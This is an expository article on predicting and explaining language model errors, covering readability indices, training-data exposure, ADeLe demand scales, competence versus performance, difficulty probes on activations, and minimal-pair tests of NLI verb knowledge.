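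They give neither the medians nor a significance test, and comparing medians can make a real trend look negligible. Suppose the readability scores of the questions answered right and wrong both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15, and the mean is 3 points lower for those answered wrong. The two curves would nearly coincide on a plot that runs from below 0 to 100, but in a logistic regression the log-odds of a right answer would rise by 3/15 = 0.2 for each standard deviation of readability. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so its accuracy would be about 75% on questions one standard deviation easier to read than average and 67% on those one standard deviation harder, a gap that few people would call minimal.

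Combining the three exam levels could also hide a trend:

| Exam level | Questions | Average length | Reading Ease | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 900 | 146 characters | Wide spread, some below 0 | 78.6% | 87.6% | 94.8% |
| II | 440 | 2,148 characters | Mostly mid-40s | 59.5% | 79.8% | 89.3% |
| III | 220 | 2,538 characters | Mostly mid-40s | 64.1% | 70.9% | 79.1% |

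The least readable questions are at Level I, where the models did best. If dense wording lowered accuracy within that level, the easier content of its questions could cancel the effect in the combined data. Level I questions are also so short that one technical term can greatly change the readability score. Readability hardly varies at the other two levels, so a trend there would be hard to detect. A regression with a separate intercept for each level would be a much better test.

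Another part of the study gives stronger evidence that reading was not the main obstacle. When Yao and colleagues added passages from the official curriculum to the questions, o1's accuracy at Level III rose from 79.1% to 87.7%, although the model had more to read. They attributed 357 (47%) of the three models' 765 remaining mistakes to missing or wrong knowledge and 228 (30%) to faulty reasoning, a category that includes misreading the question. Even if every reasoning error were a misreading, missing or wrong knowledge would still be the more common cause.

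The result also fits Watson and colleagues' finding that rare words and complex negation were only weakly associated with GPT-4o's errors. Readability therefore seems unlikely to have a large effect on how well such models answer exam questions, but it could have a modest one.

### Exposure in training

How often similar text appears in a model's training data is an alternative predictor of its errors. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in a task with a fixed procedure, where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet.

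Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, review this work and include a result on counting letters. These are some of the figures for GPT-4:

| Task | More favourable case | Less favourable case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a shift cipher | Answer is a likely sentence: 51% | Answer is an unlikely word sequence: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a likely sentence: 97% | Answer is an unlikely word sequence: 53% |
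| Count the letters in a list | There are 30: 97% | There are 29: 17% |
| Put sentences into Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Input is a likely sentence: 21% | Input is unlikely: 11% |

A linguistic index could not have predicted the letter-counting result, because a list of 29 letters is no more complex than a list of 30. However, the number 30 is more common in ordinary text. The same applies to ciphers. Shifts of 13 places are over a hundred times as common on the internet as shifts of 12, and GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced a fluent sentence with a similar structure but the wrong words, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

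The fall from 51% on likely answers to 13% on unlikely ones shows that probability matters, but it separates the model's difficulties from human ones less clearly than the counting test does. Some of the unlikely answers are jumbled words, which people also find harder to remember and copy than a sentence.

McCoy and colleagues also found that the probability of the output mattered more than the probability of the input. This is a problem for difficulty probes, because their indices nearly always describe the input. In natural language inference, the output is one of three labels, so its probability may reflect little more than a preference for one label. When a model has to write a longer answer, researchers should compute the indices for the correct answer as well as the question.

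GPT-4 is now old, and training for reasoning has removed part of the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. On rare versions of tasks, o1 did far better than earlier models and often matched its own accuracy on the common versions. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

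Some tasks were too easy to reveal a difference, so the researchers made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better with the common cipher than the rare one, provided the answers were not highly likely sentences.

The number of tokens a reasoning model produces before answering is another measure of difficulty. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning private but disclosed its length. The model scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second task. A difficulty probe could likewise use token counts when accuracy is near its ceiling. It would have to control for question length, because a model may use tokens to restate a long but easy question.

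In a 2025 test of plural formation, the size of a language's community predicted language models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. A plausible reason is that larger communities tend to produce more training text, and a model with enough examples can learn a complicated system of plurals. But community size is only a rough measure of the amount of training text, since some large communities publish little online.

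Similarly, a 2026 study of translationese, the distinctive style of translated text, found that lexical diversity stopped predicting perplexity once there was more training data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. An index may therefore predict difficulty for a model with little training but not for one with more. Perplexity does not measure accuracy on tasks such as question answering, so the same change would have to be checked separately there.

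Exposure is harder to measure than complexity because developers often keep their training data secret. Researchers can instead use word frequencies from a public collection or surprisal from another model. Surprisal also rises with unusual sentence structure, so it doesn't cleanly separate exposure from complexity. To compare the two explanations, a researcher can add word frequency to a regression that includes a complexity index. If the index's coefficient falls to nearly zero, exposure probably explains most of its trend. If it doesn't, the index may still reflect a kind of exposure that word counts miss, such as the rarity of a construction.

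### Scoring what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 rubrics to score what a model has to do to answer a question, which neither complexity nor exposure describes. Each rubric describes one demand at levels from 0 (none) to 5 or above, with three example questions for every level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate score, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

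GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people rated 50 of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's average agreement with them was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Fifty questions is a small sample for checking 18 scales, since some levels appear only once or twice.

In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) base the levels on how many people it would take to get a right answer. At level *l*, a group of 10 to the power *l* people has more than a 95% chance that at least one is correct, so the group is ten people at level 1 and ten thousand at level 4. The scales are therefore also based on human difficulty, but difficulty that comes from knowledge and reasoning rather than sentence length.

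### Characteristic curves and slices

For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's accuracy at each demand level and fit a falling logistic curve, which they call a characteristic curve:

*P*(*l*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(*l* − *a*)))

Here *P* is the probability of success at level *l*, *s* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. This resembles item response theory, except that a question's difficulty comes from the rubric rather than from other models' results. On knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would sharply lower its overall accuracy but leave its accuracy at each level, and hence its ability, unchanged.

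Levels with at least 100 questions count equally in the fit, and smaller ones count in proportion to their size, so a single odd question can't move the curve as much as it can move an average over equally weighted bins. However, the fit also includes an imaginary point at level 20 where success is zero, and this point carries half of the total weight. Abilities above 5 therefore depend partly on an assumption about questions that don't exist. Like a basic logistic regression, the curve also can't represent a model that does best at a middle level.

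Most questions make several demands at once, so a curve for one demand could easily reflect another. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure accuracy at level *l* of a demand on a "dominant" slice, which contains only questions with exactly level *l* on that demand and no higher level on any other. For example, one question about population figures has level 2 for identifying relevant information and nothing above 2, so it belongs in the level 2 slice for that demand. A question about a 58-year-old patient also has level 2 for identifying relevant information, but they leave it out because it has level 5 for applied science, which includes medicine.

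This removes questions that a model probably fails for some other reason, but it doesn't hold the other demands constant, because their maximum rises with *l*. Suppose verbal comprehension has no effect on accuracy, which starts at 100% and drops 20 points with each level of logical reasoning. In the slice for comprehension level 1, logical reasoning can be 0 or 1. In the slice for level 4, it can be anything from 0 to 4. If all permitted levels are equally common, accuracy is 90% in the first slice and 60% in the second, so the comprehension curve falls by 30 points even though comprehension has no effect.

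Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the slices depend on how the demands correlate in their collection. Setting the same maximum for the other demands at every level would isolate a demand better but would discard more questions. A regression that includes all the demands would keep every question.

### How well the scales predict errors

For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict from the 18 demand levels and unguessability whether the model would get a question right. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

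| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o's single rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unusualness, time needed and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The full set is clearly best on familiar tasks, but on entirely new benchmarks its advantage over asking GPT-4o to rate a question's difficulty shrinks to 0.05. Much of the predictive power on familiar tasks also comes from the three scores in the last row, which describe the question's familiarity, length and format more than any particular ability. A researcher who wants to explain errors, not just predict them, should therefore check how much the other scales add.

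Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the predictor's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The paper's figure for GPT-4o is an AUROC of 0.88, which means that the predictor ranks a success above a failure 88% of the time, not that it correctly predicts 88% of outcomes.

The comparisons do not include readability formulas or syntactic indices, so they can't show directly whether demand scales predict better. The closest competitor is a predictor based on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Its AUROC was 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new ones, a larger drop than for the demand scales. A question's vocabulary is therefore a good guide to its difficulty within a known benchmark, perhaps because it identifies the topic, but is less useful elsewhere. Linguistic indices could have the same limitation, since the ones that matter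 differ between datasets in Elgaar and Amiri's results.

Verbal comprehension is the scale closest to what linguistic indices are meant to capture, but it contributed little to the predictions. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the values of each score among the questions and measured how much the predictions got worse. Comprehension ranked second to last of the 19 scores overall and outside the top ten for all three families of models. Shuffling underrates a score that overlaps with others, because the predictor can get the same information from them. Even so, the result is consistent with the CFA study's conclusion that current benchmarks mostly test something other than reading.

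### Cost and interpretation

Ordinary software can compute hundreds of linguistic indices for a large dataset on a laptop, whereas the demand scales require 18 ratings from a language model for every question. When Zhou and colleagues used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-4o to produce the ratings, the AUROC on familiar tasks fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. The ratings can also be reused for each new model. Training a predictor on them takes about four seconds, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor to fine-tune a Llama model for the same job.

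A demand level is easier to interpret than a linguistic index because it describes something a reader has to do, such as logical reasoning at level 4. A verb variation of 0.75 describes the text without explaining why that value should matter. Demand levels also share a common scale, which makes slicing possible. With linguistic indices, a researcher would first have to convert the values to percentiles or another shared unit, because a sentence length of 20 words is neither higher nor lower than a verb variation of 0.75.

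The same version of a program always gives a text the same index value, while ratings depend on the model and prompt that produced them. Testing a model on questions it has rated could also make its errors look more predictable than they are. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater. GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the 15 models, so its having rated the questions does not explain the result.

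The scales also need updating. The ADeLe Team, which developed them, notes that the first version dates from early 2025 and that much more powerful models have appeared since. In the original study, the strongest models already had success rates well above zero at level 5, the highest level, which covers everything from very hard questions to ones that no current model can answer. Too many questions may be too easy to reveal a weakness in a present-day model.

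### Where a linguistic index is still the right tool

Linguistic indices are most promising for small models fine-tuned on a narrow task. These models make more errors that could come from wording, and they are trained on less text than the largest models. If the translationese result applies more widely, lexical diversity should remain predictive longest for these models. Many hospitals and companies use small models because they are cheap and can run on private data, so the errors of small models matter even though far better models exist.

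Extraction is a good example because the wording is part of the task. Elgaar and Amiri's clinical model had to mark the exact boundaries of each decision, and its errors remained strongly associated with the share of stopwords even within categories. Demand scales might not help much here, because most of the passages would probably get similar, low ratings for reasoning, which could not separate the passages the model found from those it missed. The number of words in a decision and its share of stopwords vary much more and are plausibly connected to the errors.

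The same argument applies to judging grammar. In CoLA and in grammatical error detection, the answer depends on the form of the sentence, so the model has to process its clauses and function words. A syntactic index is therefore a natural measure of difficulty, as long as the parser's mistakes on ungrammatical sentences do not create the trend.

Indices are also a cheap way to screen samples. A researcher with 50,000 samples could compute the indices for all of them, find the bins where accuracy is low, and then pay for demand ratings or carefully checked rewrites of a few hundred samples. Some of these should come from bins where the model does well, for comparison. For a large current model on exam questions, it makes more sense to start with ratings of the knowledge and reasoning each question requires, and to use readability only as a control.

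## What an accuracy trend shows about knowledge inside the model

A researcher can use an accuracy trend to find samples that a model is likely to get wrong, even without knowing why it fails on them. A claim about what the model knows also needs an explanation of the errors. Elgaar and Amiri make such a claim when they conclude that their approach "can uncover latent linguistic knowledge".

### From a falling trend to missing knowledge

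The argument from the verb-variation plot to a gap in RoBERTa's knowledge has four premises and a conclusion. Each has a rival explanation.

| Step | In the example | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The index measures a linguistic property | Verb variation measures how varied the verbs are | It partly measures length |
| 2. Accuracy falls as the index rises | RoBERTa is right less often where verb variation is high | The fall comes from thinly filled bins or from how annotators selected the pairs |
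| 3. The property causes the fall | Varied verbs make RoBERTa fail | Passages with varied verbs also differ in topic or in the inference they require |
| 4. The cause is missing knowledge | RoBERTa can't interpret the verbs | RoBERTa interprets them but fails at something else the pair requires |
| 5. So the model lacks that knowledge | RoBERTa lacks knowledge of verbs | "Knowledge of verbs" covers many abilities, and RoBERTa may have most of them |

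If each of the four premises in this chain has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. RoBERTa might still lack the knowledge, but the plot would be a poor reason to think so.

Statistical controls and rewriting experiments can test whether varied verbs cause the errors, but they can't show that missing knowledge is the reason. If RoBERTa fails more often after a researcher replaces "said" with "claimed", it may not have learned what "claimed" means, or it may have learned to answer "neutral" whenever that word appears.

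Deleting the verbs gives some evidence of how much RoBERTa relies on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted one class of words at a time from both texts of each NLI pair. For each model, they report the percentage of its advantage over guessing that remains:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

One model in the study, a RoBERTa-large that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI and other NLI data, averaged 56.1% accuracy over the three rounds of ANLI. Without verbs, it kept 66% of its advantage over chance (about 48% accuracy), but without nouns it kept only 24% (about 39% accuracy). The study's eight large language models kept between 47% and 68% of their advantage on ANLI without verbs.

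Most of what these models get right on ANLI therefore doesn't depend on verbs. The result is less informative about their errors. RoBERTa's accuracy may fall only slightly without verbs because most pairs are solvable without them, or because RoBERTa uses verbs poorly, which is the conclusion drawn from the plot. Repeating the deletion in each verb-variation bin would help to distinguish these explanations. If RoBERTa can't use varied verbs, deleting them should reduce its accuracy only slightly in the bin with the most variation, and more in the bin with the least.

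### Right answers without the knowledge

A flat accuracy trend doesn't prove that a model has the knowledge, because a classifier can often choose the right label without reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of the test pairs in SNLI and about 53% of those in MultiNLI, a similar dataset with premises from several genres. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

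If a researcher plotted this classifier's accuracy on SNLI against the verb variation of the premises, accuracy should be close to 67% in every bin. Annotators wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, so the premise alone does not help predict the label. The trend would be flat and well above chance, even though the classifier has seen none of the verbs in the premises.

The classifier succeeds because annotators followed habits when writing each kind of hypothesis. They often contradicted a caption by using a negation or by writing that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. They wrote entailed hypotheses by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". They often added a purpose to neutral hypotheses, such as "to catch a stick". That phrase comes from the example in the instructions, which may have encouraged the habit.

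Habits like these can also create a trend. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. A model that had learned only these associations would be right about half the time on the longest and shortest hypotheses, and probably less often in between. A researcher who plotted its accuracy against sentence length might look for a syntactic explanation of the dip in the middle.

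Gururangan and colleagues called a pair "hard" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Running a difficulty probe on only the hard pairs would reduce the influence of cues but not remove it. They point out that dropping every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailment pairs, making it a new cue.

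Newer datasets have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such cues in hypotheses written by language models. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, may be an exception. Two models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores of 77% to 88% with the premise and 21% to 29%, below chance, without it. However, a model that always answers "neutral" when it has no premise would score about 17% if F1 is averaged over three equally common labels. A classifier trained on the hypotheses could still find cues that these models did not use.

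A model can also be right without the relevant knowledge because it has memorised the examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate memorisation from the use of cues. They had two language models write hypotheses for sentences published after 1 September 2026, either in MultiNLI's style or under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. After people checked the labels, 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 without those cues remained. None of the eight models under test could have seen these pairs. When the researchers deleted nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the pairs without the cues. The difference reversed when the researchers instead deleted function words, which carry many of the cues.

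ANLI offers fewer cues to the correct label than MultiNLI does. But on ANLI's second round, RoBERTa did almost as well with the hypotheses alone as with the premises included. Its correct answers there are therefore weak evidence that it understood the premise, whether the premise's verb variation is high or low.

### Wrong answers despite the knowledge

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows how to conjugate "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

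To find out whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from an obstacle to showing it, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists had infants watch objects rather than handle them, the infants stared longer at one that floated without support, as if it surprised them. Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees may be unable to pronounce English, so one project taught a chimpanzee sign language. The chimpanzee learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

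*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies the same reasoning to 13 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. In one experiment, the models had to distinguish "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The demanding version asked which sentence was more grammatical and required the answer 1 or 2. In the simpler version, the researchers asked no question and checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability.

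The models generally did better on the simpler version. The Pythia and OLMo models scored about 50% when asked directly, no better than guessing, so a researcher who only asked directly would have concluded that they knew nothing about these rules. The gap between the two versions tended to be larger for smaller models. Statistical tests supported this for grammar (only just, at *p* = 0.046), word prediction and number patterns, but not for a set of trick questions.

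Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model at ten points in its training. It did well on the low-demand versions of the word prediction and number pattern tasks earlier than on the high-demand versions. Rising accuracy on complex samples during training may therefore mean that a model is getting better at the task, even if it already had the linguistic knowledge.

RoBERTa-large has fewer parameters than any of these 13 models, but as a fine-tuned classifier it doesn't have to interpret a question. An ANLI pair may require a calculation with dates or an obscure fact as well as an understanding of the verbs, and RoBERTa can fail at any of these.

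A preference for one answer can also make accuracy a poor measure of what a model has learned. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from MultiNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the pairs. Judging by raw accuracy, it seemed to have kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing. To remove any constant preference, they subtracted each answer's average score over all the pairs before picking the highest. The figure rose to 49%.

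A difficulty probe could apply this correction within each bin, provided that each answer option is correct about equally often there. If accuracy in the top bin recovers, complex wording had mainly shifted the model's preference among the options, and the model still had information about the right answer.

Researchers disagree about where to look for competence in a language model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) looks for competence in the probabilities a model gives to strings of words, and for performance in its answers to prompts. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) measures competence from activations instead. In that study, training models to follow instructions improved their performance but hardly changed their competence scores.

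*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) objects that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost exclusively to discount models' successes, although it applies equally to their failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that critics may expect near-perfect accuracy from a network while excusing human errors. But it considers the possibility that human competence and performance are closer than many linguists assume, in which case human errors should count too.

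If a model's failures can be blamed on length when sentences are long and on the answer format when they are short, no result can count as evidence that the model lacks knowledge. A researcher should therefore name the suspected obstacle in advance and test whether accuracy recovers without it. If RoBERTa still misreads a verb in a four-word premise with an obvious answer, missing knowledge becomes a much better explanation.

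### Reading difficulty from activations

Since a model's answers can mislead in both directions, several researchers have looked for signs of difficulty in its activations. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) ran 500 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) through 60 models and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. Each problem had a difficulty score calculated from students' results. They trained a linear probe to predict this score as a weighted sum of the activations.

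On held-out problems, the probe's best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for students. On GSM8K, where the difficulty scores came from language models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models. However, the two figures come from different sets of problems, and GSM8K's grade-school problems are probably more alike, which would make them harder to rank.

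Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made a fairer comparison by using the same AMC problems to study difficulty for students and for models. They had each model attempt every problem several times, then trained one probe to predict difficulty for students and another to predict the model's success rate. As baselines, they trained predictors that used only weighted word counts or only problem length. The table gives the rank correlations on test problems.

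| What the probe predicts | From activations | From word counts | From length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty for students (all models) | 0.83–0.87 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.15 |
| Success rate of Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B and 7B) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, little reasoning | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, much reasoning | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Word counts alone predict difficulty for students quite well, so much of what the probe finds in the activations may be a problem's topic, such as whether it concerns probability or simple percentages. The length predictor is in effect a difficulty probe that uses one index. Length is more closely related to the models' success than to difficulty for students, but the relation is weak.

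The measured success rates are also noisy, which lowers the correlations. GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem only five times. If its true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect predictor would correlate at about 0.85 with the measured rates. The Qwen models attempted each problem 50 times, which would raise that limit to about 0.98, so noise can't explain why their probes reached only 0.64.

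A model can represent a problem as hard without being able to solve it. In Lugoloobi and Russell's results, a model with half a billion parameters had a correlation of 0.82 on the AMC problems, close to the 0.88 of a model with 70 billion, though the smaller model presumably solves far fewer of them.

### Controls for a probe

A probing classifier may succeed because it has memorised its training examples, even if the network never learned the property. To measure this, researchers use a control task. They give every distinct word a random label, so that "dog" might always belong to class 3, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned random labels during its own training, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If a probe identifies 95% of parts of speech but only 55% of the random labels, the network probably represents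 parts of speech, whereas 90% on the random labels would make the same result weak evidence.

Word counts are a more useful comparison for a probe that predicts the difficulty of whole problems, because they show how much a researcher could predict without the network. Neither comparison shows that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers change the network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

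Lugoloobi and Russell tried this on a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by shifting its activations towards "easy" along the direction their probe had found. Its accuracy on 500 problems rose. In one example, the unmodified model repeated a word until it reached the length limit, while the modified one wrote code and found the answer. The shift may therefore have helped by preventing repetition, whether or not it changed how the model represented difficulty. Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions would help separate these explanations.

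*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a control can matter. The researchers used a probe to find attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words, that seemed to respond to easy or hard problems. Strengthening some of these heads and weakening others in Qwen2.5-7B changed the probe's predictions as expected, but this result was partly circular because the same probe had selected the heads.

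They then checked the result with a separately trained probe. Adjusting the selected heads to make problems look easier lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.135, while adjusting random heads lowered it by 0.370. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the selected heads had the larger effect (0.653 against 0.073 for random heads), so the result depends on the model.

### Diverse words and syntactic structure

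Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, connect activations to a property much closer to a linguistic index. They used structural probes, which try to recover the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. In "The dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two links apart. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the activations for two words, the probe looks for a matrix *B* such that

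‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words *i* and *j*

A program then connects the words into a tree with the smallest possible total distance. Vigneaux and colleagues did this for BERT and four other models on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They measured the share of links recovered separately for 42 grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, and looked for properties that explained the differences. For BERT, they found

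share recovered = 1.045 − 0.082*H* − 0.252*m* + 0.163*s*

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the log distance between the linked words. *H* is the diversity of the heads (the words on which the others depend), measured as an entropy in bits that counts similar words as partly the same. One more bit of diversity, roughly a doubling of the effective number of different heads, lowers the share by about 8 percentage points. Doubling the typical distance lowers it by about 17 percentage points. Together, the three properties account for 74% of the variance between relations.

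The study includes a control, a RoBERTa model pretrained on sentences with their words in random order. The pattern did not appear in that model, so information about which words tend to occur together is not enough to produce it.

This links lexical diversity to a measurement inside the model, but it doesn't confirm the explanation based on verb variation. *H* describes a relation across a whole collection of texts, so the verb-object relation has the same *H* in every sentence, however varied that sentence's verbs are. *H* also treats "said" and "claimed" as similar, while verb variation counts them as completely different.

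A more direct test would compare each ANLI passage's verb variation with the share of its links that a probe recovers from RoBERTa. If that share fell as verb variation rose, and RoBERTa made more errors on passages with poorly recovered links, the case for a problem with syntax would be stronger. It would still be incomplete because, as Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has proved that the models use the structure these probes detect.

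### Testing one rule at a time

Minimal pairs test a particular piece of knowledge much more directly than a difficulty probe, which compares texts that differ in many ways at once. The two sentences about Rachelle's chair are such a pair because they differ only in whether the noun agrees with "that". Hu and Frank took 650 pairs from BLiMP, a collection that covers many grammatical rules. Both sentences in a pair have nearly the same words and length, so vocabulary and length can't explain a consistent preference for the grammatical one.

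A model could still pass by remembering common phrases such as "that chair". A careful test therefore includes rare nouns, as well as phrases with other words between the determiner and the noun, such as "that old wooden chair". Passing this test would be good evidence that the model has learned the agreement rule, but would reveal little about how well it understands verb meanings.

Minimal pairs for NLI can test verb meanings. For example, the premises "The guard knew that the door was open" and "The guard thought that the door was open" can each be paired with the hypothesis "The door was open". The right answer is entailment for "knew" and neutral for "thought". A model that reads only the hypothesis gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both right. A model that guesses at random among the three labels will get both right one time in nine.

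A third premise, "The guard didn't know that the door was open", tests for another shortcut. This premise also implies that the door was open, so a model that associates negation with contradiction will fail.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose RoBERTa fails most pairs of this kind. Before concluding that it hasn't learned which verbs imply that a statement is true, a researcher should check that it can handle the format. If it can, it should pass equally short pairs that depend on other words, such as the premises "The guard opened the door" and "The guard painted the door", each paired with the hypothesis "The guard opened the door".

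The researcher could then train a probing classifier on RoBERTa's activations to separate verbs like "know" from verbs like "think", and test it on verbs left out of its training. If the classifier does no better than a predictor that doesn't use the activations, that supports the claim that RoBERTa lacks the knowledge, although a different probe might find it. If the classifier does much better, RoBERTa represents the distinction, and the more likely problem is that the model has not learned to use it for NLI.

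A high score is also not enough to show that RoBERTa has the knowledge. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) offers the criterion that relevant linguistic properties should determine the model's answers and irrelevant ones should not affect them. RoBERTa should therefore change its answer when "knew" becomes "thought", but not when "guard" becomes "nurse". The same should hold for verbs that did not appear in its NLI training. Replacing its activations for "thought" with those for "knew" should also move its answer towards entailment.

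A gap in knowledge found this way may still explain little of the original trend. To estimate how much it explains, the researcher would repeat the ANLI analysis without the pairs that depend on such verbs. If accuracy falls by 10 points from the lowest bin to the highest with all the pairs, and by 8 points without those pairs, the missing knowledge accounts for at most about a fifth of the trend.
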